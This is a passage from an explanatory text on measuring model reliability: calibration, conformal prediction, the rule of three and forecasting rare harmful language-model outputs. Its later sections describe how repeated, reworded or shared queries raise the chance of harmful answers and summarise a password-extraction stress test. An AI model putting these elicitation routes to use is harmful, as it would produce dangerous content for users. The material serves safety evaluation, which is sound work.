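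For very simple models, however, a training bound can be tighter than one from held-out cases. Suppose a hospital would otherwise hold back a tenth of its cases for testing. At 95% confidence, the margin added to the measured error is smaller when all the cases are used for training if the model can be described in 38 bits or fewer. A readmission score that gives each of nine predictors a whole number of points from 0 to 15 takes 36 bits. The hospital could choose the points using all its data and still have a limit on the error, provided it fixed the cut-off and the list of predictors in advance.

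For large networks, the bounds are more useful for explaining why some overfit and others don't. A network with far more parameters than training cases can still have a short description, unless it has memorised random labels.

The disagreement method is also useful without a simple surrogate. Developers often store a network's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, which creates a new, untested model. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models that classify product reviews with versions stored at four bits per weight. The best methods bounded the difference in true error at about 2 percentage points. A hospital could do the same with its own network by running both versions on 10,000 records, which doctors wouldn't need to label. If the versions disagree on 100 records, the smaller version's true error is at most 2.2 points higher than the original's, with 95% confidence.

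## Uncertainty about a single prediction

An error limit describes a model's average over many cases, but a doctor about to send one patient home wants to know how far to trust the forecast for that patient. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models can both be right 90% of the time and still differ greatly in usefulness. Users can tell which answers to check if a model reports low confidence mainly when it is wrong, but not if it is equally confident every time.

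### An interval for one patient

The ten-parameter readmission model can give an interval with each forecast. It first adds up a score, s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉, and then converts the score into a probability. Standard software estimates the variance of each coefficient and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far their errors rise and fall together. With x₀ = 1, the variance of the score is

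Var(s) = sum over all j and k of xⱼ × xₖ × Cov(bⱼ, bₖ)

The square root of this is the score's standard error. The analyst calculates the score plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, then converts both ends into probabilities. A forecast of 20% corresponds to a score of −1.39. With a standard error of 0.3, the interval runs from 12% to 31%. For a patient with a rare combination of age and earlier admissions, the standard error might be 1.0, and the interval for the same forecast would run from 3% to 64%. The interval assumes that the formula is correct. It gives a range for the patient's probability of returning, not a prediction of whether the patient will return.

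The ten coefficients have 55 variances and covariances, while the network's ten million weights have about 50 trillion. The bigger obstacles are that the usual formula for the covariances has no solution when there are more weights than training cases, and that an interval around one set of weights would leave out the models that other random seeds produce.

Researchers therefore use approximations. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from these distributions. An ensemble is several networks trained with different seeds, and the spread of their predictions is the measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and repeats each prediction with different units randomly switched off. None of these reliably detects an error that all the networks share. In Teney and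 colleagues' experiment with four tiles, every standard network relied on the handwritten digit, so an ensemble of them would have agreed even when the digit was uninformative.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To check this, a tester sorts held-out cases by confidence and counts the correct answers in each group. For 1,000 cases, the results might look like this:

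| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 8 percentage points, all of it due to overconfidence.

This measure is too high when groups are small. In a group of only 20 cases, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence will still show an average gap of about 7 points by chance. A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence values are useless. The model in the table is right 75.5% of the time overall, so if it reported 75.5% confidence for every case, its calibration error would be zero, but users could no longer tell which answers to check.

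The Brier score avoids this second problem. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.183, slightly better than the 0.185 it would get by always reporting 75.5%. Although the model is overconfident, its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

### Larger image networks and a one-number correction

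Deep learning researchers paid more attention to calibration after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared old and new image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a five-layer network had a calibration error of 4.9 points, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an error of 16.5 points. In further tests, calibration error grew with network depth and with width.

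One explanation for the overconfidence of large networks is the way they are trained. Once a network classifies nearly every training picture correctly, it can still raise its confidence to reduce the loss −log(q), where q is the probability it gives the correct label. A larger network has more capacity to do so. In one training run, the error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on the same pictures rose because the network's probabilities were getting worse.

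Guo and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a single number, the temperature T, before converting them into probabilities. In a yes-or-no task, a score of 3 gives a probability of 95%. With T = 2, the score becomes 1.5 and the probability 82%. The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on a validation set. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the larger network's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 points.

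The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the finding of overconfidence does not hold for all large networks and that training methods have improved considerably since 2017. It notes that ResNet-50, the classifier D'Amour and colleagues retrained 50 times, usually does well on calibration tests.

### Language models before and after post-training

A language model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer or the confidence it states in words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a version of this probability that also works for free text. They had a model answer the same question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share of the answers as its confidence. Base models with up to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated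 when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further as assistants were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

The difference in training goals suggests why reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident. Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, one of which is right 70% of the time, and a model gives that answer with probability q. Ordinary training on text minimises the average loss, −0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers maximises 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The model then always gives the same answer, so its measured confidence is 100%, but it is right only 70% of the time.

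*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base models with assistant versions of the same models on MMLU, using the probabilities each model gave to all four answer options.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
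| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Within each family, the larger assistant was better calibrated than the smaller one, so size alone does not explain the overconfidence.

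Asking the assistants for a percentage gave worse results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model all four options in turn and asked how confident it was that each was correct. The calibration errors ranged from 41 to 71 points. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that claimed 95% confidence every time would have an error of 70 points. When an answer appeared in the user's message instead of being presented as the model's own, stated confidence fell by an average of 18 points, and so did the calibration error. Lower confidence alone could produce that improvement, so the improvement does not show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

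Problems that require reasoning show the same pattern. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 30 points for every model it tested on mathematics, and more overconfidence after reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Developers can restore calibration with a further round of ordinary fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, according to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026). They can also include a Brier penalty in the reward. If a model is right with probability 0.7 and states confidence c, its expected penalty is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that small models trained with such a penalty were well calibrated on mathematics problems, while those rewarded only for correct answers were the most overconfident.

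Buyers seldom get calibration figures for commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although they say they may have missed isolated cases. Some outside testers do measure calibration. Scale AI, which helped create the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence but ranks the models by accuracy.

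Faulty answer keys can distort these measurements too. According to an encyclopedia article on the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If 10% of a test's answers are wrong, a model that is always right and 99% confident will score 90% and appear overconfident by 9 percentage points.

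### Confident answers on unfamiliar inputs

A model can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be wrong about every unfamiliar case. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, 980 of them on familiar cases and 20 on cases unlike anything in its training data. If it gets 900 of the familiar cases right and all 20 unfamiliar ones wrong, its accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. Temperature scaling does not help, because it applies the same temperature to every case. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) notes that the method has no mechanism for improving calibration under distribution shift.

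*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compares six other methods to see whether they can recognise unfamiliar cases. The researchers generated the data, with two inputs and two overlapping classes, so they knew the correct probabilities. Four methods used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential learning, in which one network estimates its own uncertainty. The other two were a Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between a new case and the training cases, and a mixture model, which estimates how common each kind of case is.

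All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test cases. Most of the data lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, so the researchers also tested points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units away. At those distances, the Gaussian process gave probabilities near 50% with high uncertainty, while the neural networks mostly gave probabilities near 0% or 100% with almost no uncertainty. The networks in an ensemble rarely disagreed about these points.

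The cause may be the units in most modern networks, which output either zero or a weighted sum. Far enough from the data, this makes the network's score change linearly with distance. If the score rises by 0.1 per step, moving 100 steps further out raises a probability from 50% to 99.995%. Replacing these units with ones with bounded output helped only sometimes.

In another test, Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, so the correct probability was 50% everywhere. Far from the data, the probabilities from ensembles and dropout varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. With suitable settings, evidential learning gave the correct 50%, but its uncertainty estimates were almost zero even where it had no data. The Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates fell to almost zero everywhere as the training set grew. Only the mixture model combined probabilities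 near 50% with high uncertainty far from the data, though the researchers could test it with at most 2,000 training cases. They warn against generalising from three simple datasets, but it is not reassuring that the other five methods failed on such an easy problem.

Logistic regression has a similar weakness because its score is linear everywhere. If a coefficient is clearly above zero, even the lower end of the interval approaches 100% as the input grows. But a hospital can compare a patient's nine measurements with the ranges in the training data and disregard the forecast if any of them lies far outside its range. With 2,000 inputs, a patient can have an unfamiliar combination of values even when each value is ordinary.

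### Intervals that exist but cannot be computed

Another approach is to train two extra networks, one whose output is always below the main network's and one whose output is always above it. A narrow gap between these two outputs is supposed to mean the prediction is reliable. Researchers proposed this for tasks such as reconstructing medical images from scanner measurements, where two different images can produce the same measurements.

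Mathematicians have proved that, for some collections of training sets, every training set has a best pair of such networks, but no algorithm can compute that pair for all the sets beyond a certain accuracy. This is true even if the algorithm can make random choices and is given a main network that already fits the training data.

The difficulty comes from rounding. Suppose two training images differ but have exactly the same measurements. The best interval for those measurements must then include both images. If the measurements differ even slightly, the two networks can fit each image separately, and both intervals have zero width. A computer works with rounded numbers, and no finite number of digits is enough to confirm that two measurements are exactly equal. An algorithm may therefore report no uncertainty when there is a lot, or the reverse.

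The proof concerns specially constructed training sets and the best possible intervals, so it does not show that useful intervals are impossible for ordinary data. Because it also extends to other sufficiently flexible kinds of function, the number of layers is not the cause.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need the best interval, or even a good model. It returns a set of possible answers, and the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, or at whatever rate the user chooses. The version called split conformal prediction works as follows for a network that diagnoses breathlessness:

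1. The hospital freezes the network and collects 999 calibration cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. For each case, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the network found the truth unlikely.
3. It sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, it calculates the score of every possible diagnosis and returns all those that score no higher than the threshold.

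If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60% | 0.40 | yes |
| Heart failure | 25% | 0.75 | yes |
| Asthma | 10% | 0.90 | no |
| Blood clot in the lung | 5% | 0.95 | no |

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every order of the cases is equally probable. As Grefsrud and colleagues note, this is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one population. If the 999 calibration cases and the new patient are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. If its rank is from 1 to 900, at most 899 calibration scores are below it, so it does not exceed the threshold and the set contains the true diagnosis. The probability of this is 900/1,000,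 or 90%, and ties can only raise it.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, the guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters. It also holds when the network's probabilities are not calibrated, but an overconfident network needs larger sets. For example, if the network often gives the correct diagnosis a probability of only 1%, the threshold rises to 0.99, and the sets include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1%.

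The method works the same way for a language model that answers multiple-choice questions. Free text is harder because nobody can score every possible answer. A tester can have the model answer each question many times and group the answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. But if the sampled answers include the right one for only 80% of questions, no threshold can produce sets that contain it 90% of the time.

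### What 90% coverage leaves out

The 90% is an average over patients. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, but for only 45% of the rest, the overall coverage is still 90%. A hospital can calculate a separate threshold for each group it knows about if it has enough cases from each. A set with only one diagnosis also doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. If half the sets contain one diagnosis and are right 84% of the time, while the larger sets are right 96% of the time, the average is again 90%.

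The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. The true coverage for a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point with 999 calibration cases, and by about three with 99.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which distribution shift breaks. Suppose model B, which predicts complications from night-time blood tests, always gives its top answer a probability of 90%. In the first hospital, that answer is right for 90% of patients. If the hospital asks for 85% coverage, the threshold will almost certainly be 0.1, and every set will contain only the top answer. In the second hospital, where the model is wrong for 90% of patients, every set will still contain only the top answer, so a doctor couldn't tell from the size of the sets that they contain the truth only 10% of the time.

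A set can also be too large to be useful. A procedure that listed every diagnosis for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest would have 90% coverage but would give a doctor no useful information. The hospital should measure how many diagnoses the sets usually contain, as well as how often they include the right one.

Higher coverage needs more data and usually produces larger sets. With 999 calibration cases, the method can guarantee at most 99.9% coverage without listing every diagnosis. At that level, the threshold is the largest of the 999 scores, so a single calibration case with the wrong recorded diagnosis could push it close to 1, and the sets would then include almost every diagnosis.

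## Failures too rare to appear in a test set

Conformal prediction needs more calibration cases for higher coverage, and other tests likewise need more cases to detect very rare failures. If a language model answers a million queries a day and one in a million gets a dangerous answer, that failure will happen about once a day, but a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it.

### The rule of three

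Suppose a model fails on a share p of all queries. It passes one randomly drawn test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper limit on p after n clean tests, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

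p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, much tighter than Hoeffding's margin of 3.9 points. But a model at that limit would still fail 3,000 times a day if it handled a million queries daily. Showing that a model fails at most once in a million queries takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and showing the same rate takes 4.7 million tests. A hospital with 1,000 discharges a month would need 250 years to collect three million cases.

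Like Hoeffding's inequality, the rule does not depend on the model's size. It limits what anyone can establish about a model by observing only its inputs and outputs.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The requirement is therefore not excessive, especially since an aircraft has many critical systems.

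In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that met this target would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to run three times as long to support the target with 95% confidence.

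Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut, fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to the target. On that line, reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and removing it helps less.

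Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of odds. If an observer has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the exact form of the rule of three to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how far test cars would have to drive to support three claims with 95% confidence, and how long 100 cars would take, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

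| Claim | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Estimate of the death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 5 billion | 225 years |

Even after five billion miles, the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to support a claim about injuries.

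*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes studies of this kind for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because that comes from the formula for clean tests. It matters little for the other two figures, because those tests would involve about 96 and 43 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to be reasonably accurate.

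*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, makes a more important reply. It argues that anyone developing a car would take abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and the only alternative is a rate of 2. The chance of driving 100 million miles without a death is 61% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one, so a test without a death raises their confidence from 90% to about 98%. Without that prior confidence, the same test would only rule out rates above 3.

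This reasoning is correct, but the engineers need good grounds for the initial 90%. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, after testing it for only 1,000. To reach that conclusion, the observer must essentially have believed it before the test began.

### What engineers can add to testing

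For simple systems, design analysis can provide those grounds. The ten-parameter readmission model computes its score as a sum, so a hospital can calculate the lowest forecast the model could give a patient with ten earlier admissions by setting each of the other eight predictors to the value that lowers the score most. This calculation covers every such patient, including those too rare to appear in a test set.

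Engineers can also use known physical limits. If a bridge holds twice the expected load, they can be confident that it will hold the normal one, because the strain changes smoothly with the load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity, and that it fails because of unexpected combinations of events rather than too much of one identifiable stress. A good record with similar products helps only a little. If a company's method has succeeded in all ten of its projects and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next project an 11/12 chance of success, far below the near certainty required.

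A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. A proof that a language model never gives a harmful answer would also need an exact definition of a harmful answer. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proofs and reliability calculations are feasible only if engineers design the system for them, for instance by limiting the number of parts that interact. Developers do not design large networks this way.

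Redundancy is another way around the rule of three, but only if the redundant programs fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in 100 million. Testing each program on 30,000 inputs without a failure could support the one in 10,000 figure. But failures are not independent when the same inputs are hard for both programs. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program independently fails on 1% of those and never on the rest. Each fails on one input in 10,000 overall, but both fail on one in a million, which is 100 times the rate if all their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli note that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates. The assumption would be especially doubtful for two networks trained on the same data, since image classifiers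 often make the same mistakes.

Independence can still be a useful first guess. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes estimating probabilities from a system's structure, without proof or sampling, by treating two events as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. About one in ln N numbers near a large number N is prime, so if x and x + 2 are treated as independent, both should be prime in about one in (ln N)² cases. Known corrections change this estimate by only about 30%. The same argument fails for x and x + 1, because one of them is always even. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method with all the properties they wanted, so their work does not yet give developers a way to calculate a network's failure rate.

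In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the argument they had made 20 years earlier. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the simulator and the program that checks the answers therefore mattered more. If an automatic checker misses half of all failures, three million clean results support only a failure rate limit of two in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier reactor.

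### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model that chooses its words partly at random gives testers more information than a pass or a fail. It may answer a query safely 9,999 times out of 10,000 and harmfully once. The probability of the harmful answer shows how close the query comes to causing a failure, even if no failure occurs during the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the riskiest query among many more than they tested. The method has four steps:

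1. For each of, say, 1,000 test queries, the tester estimates the probability p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour.
2. The tester converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. The tester plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, which is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
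4. The tester fits a straight line to these ten points and extends it. The score at which the line reaches a share of 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. The plot becomes a straight line under one of them, the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues assume this pattern and then check how well it predicts.

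On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third at each step:

| Queries | Probability of the behaviour on the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
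| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

If the tester had sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the test would almost certainly have found no failures. The rule of three would then have put an upper limit of 0.3% on the average failure rate, but it would not have shown that some queries in deployment could be much riskier.

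To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics, all asking for hazardous information. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each query. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the correct probability in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases.

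Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error was usually a small absolute one. But a developer who wants to know whether a failure will occur once a year or ten times a day needs a small relative error.

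A failure can also become likely over many queries even when no single query is very risky. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, for up to 500,000 queries. They could not check forecasts for the billions of queries that a popular model receives, because they would have had to generate and score about that many.

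### Importance sampling

Most of the computation goes into measuring how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this computation by choosing one harmful answer in advance and calculating the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. This is quick, but it ignores every other harmful answer. Sampling answers and counting the harmful ones accounts for all of them, but it takes tens of thousands of samples to estimate a probability of one in 10,000.

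Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to measure a rare failure by sampling from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001, while an unsafe copy gives it with probability 0.5. In 500 answers from the copy, the harmful one appears about 250 times. The tester weights each appearance by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The average over the 500 answers is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. A tester who took 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful one.

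In general, with k answers drawn from the copy, the estimate is

(1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the original / probability under the copy)

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built unsafe copies of a model by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. They mixed each copy with the original in various ways and chose the version expected to give the most precise estimates. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

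They also showed why one answer per query is a poor test. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training, and had another language model judge the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
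| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could account for part of the last column. If the judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would have at least one answer marked harmful even if the model were perfectly safe. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo's answers, but the column may still overstate how many requests eventually get a harmful answer.

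Importance sampling can underestimate how often the original model fails. If the original sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe copy hardly ever does, a sample from the copy will usually miss that failure. Mixing in some of the original model makes this less likely. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital that buys answers from a supplier's server can't use it.

### Training a model to fail predictably

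A straight-line forecast can be wrong even when the tester knows every probability exactly. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error into several parts. One is chance variation in the highest test scores, which no training can remove. Another arises when the true tail is curved, and a third when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test set lacks, because a line fitted to ordinary queries contains no information about that kind.

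One test of the forecast used real user prompts that a public collection marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Real prompts are probably more varied than the queries in that experiment, which a language model wrote for each topic from similar instructions.

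Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make its failures easier to forecast, instead of changing the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large collection of queries at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set and use the squared forecast error as the loss. Training can reduce this loss by making the model more dangerous in a predictable way. In one trial without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks the part of each training step that would raise a query's risk.

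In the main language experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. A small share of prompts were especially effective attacks, but they were so rare that the test set usually contained none. The new training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to keep the password reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps. The new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to perform well, although a simple correction to the forecast then helped the new method more.

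The results on real prompts were more modest. A gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. In earlier runs on the same prompts, both the main method and ordinary safety training had ruined the models' replies. The largest trained model had only eight billion parameters. Most of the risk scores also depended only on the first word of a reply, so a model could have improved its score by failing later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in the password experiment. The original model revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained model revealed it in none. If the replies are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.04% on the trained model's leak rate.

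### When users search for failures

The rule of three and the tail forecasts both assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same population. Suppose one deployment query in 10,000 is of a kind that no tester included, and the model always fails on that kind. Its failure rate in deployment is then at least one in 10,000, even if it passed three million tests. Comparing the two populations may not reveal the problem, because they can be almost identical on average and still differ greatly in their riskiest queries. In the password experiment, when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test sets only from the mildest kind of prompt, the original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training corrected most of this increase, but it required samples of the deployment prompts.

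Users who want a model to fail make the mismatch worse, because they don't choose their queries at random. The simplest method is to repeat the same query. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, a user who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Rewording can work much faster. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, with no attempt to defeat the safety training. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5 rose from one in 5,000 to 45%. A user who tries several wordings and keeps the one that works most often will therefore see failures at a rate far above the average.

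People also share queries that make a model fail. Suppose one query in a million causes a failure, and the model receives a million queries a day. Ordinary use then produces about one failure a day. If someone publishes one of these queries and 1% of the next day's queries copy it, the model fails 10,000 times that day. The original tests correctly measured the risk from ordinary use, but they put no limit on the risk from copied queries.

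Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case on queries they had not used for the estimate, with good results. But they divided the paraphrases at random, so most requests had wordings in both sets, and the second set was only about twice as large as the first. This was much easier than predicting what a determined attacker will try.

Developers can search for failures before deployment. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss others because developers look in the wrong place. They suggest continuing to measure the riskiest queries after release, when the data come from actual users and developers can update the forecast as those users change their behaviour.

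## Sensitivity to changes in the input

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its input changes. An analyst can work this out from the coefficients of a small model, but for a network the result depends on which case the analyst starts from and which changes they try. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can make a language model much more likely to give a harmful answer.

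### One slope or many

In a linear regression, raising the input x₁ by 1 changes every prediction by its coefficient b₁. In a logistic regression, it changes every score (the log-odds) by b₁, and the probability p changes at a rate of b₁ × p(1 − p). In the Shanghai data, each extra day in hospital multiplied the odds of readmission by 1.016, so b₁ is ln(1.016), or about 0.016. An extra day therefore adds about 0.25 percentage points to a forecast of 20% and 0.4 points to a forecast of 50%. The size of the change depends on the forecast, but its direction is always the same, and both can be calculated from one coefficient.

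A network's slope can change sign from patient to patient. The local derivative measures it at one point:

∂f/∂xᵢ = limit, as h shrinks to zero, of (f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x)) / h

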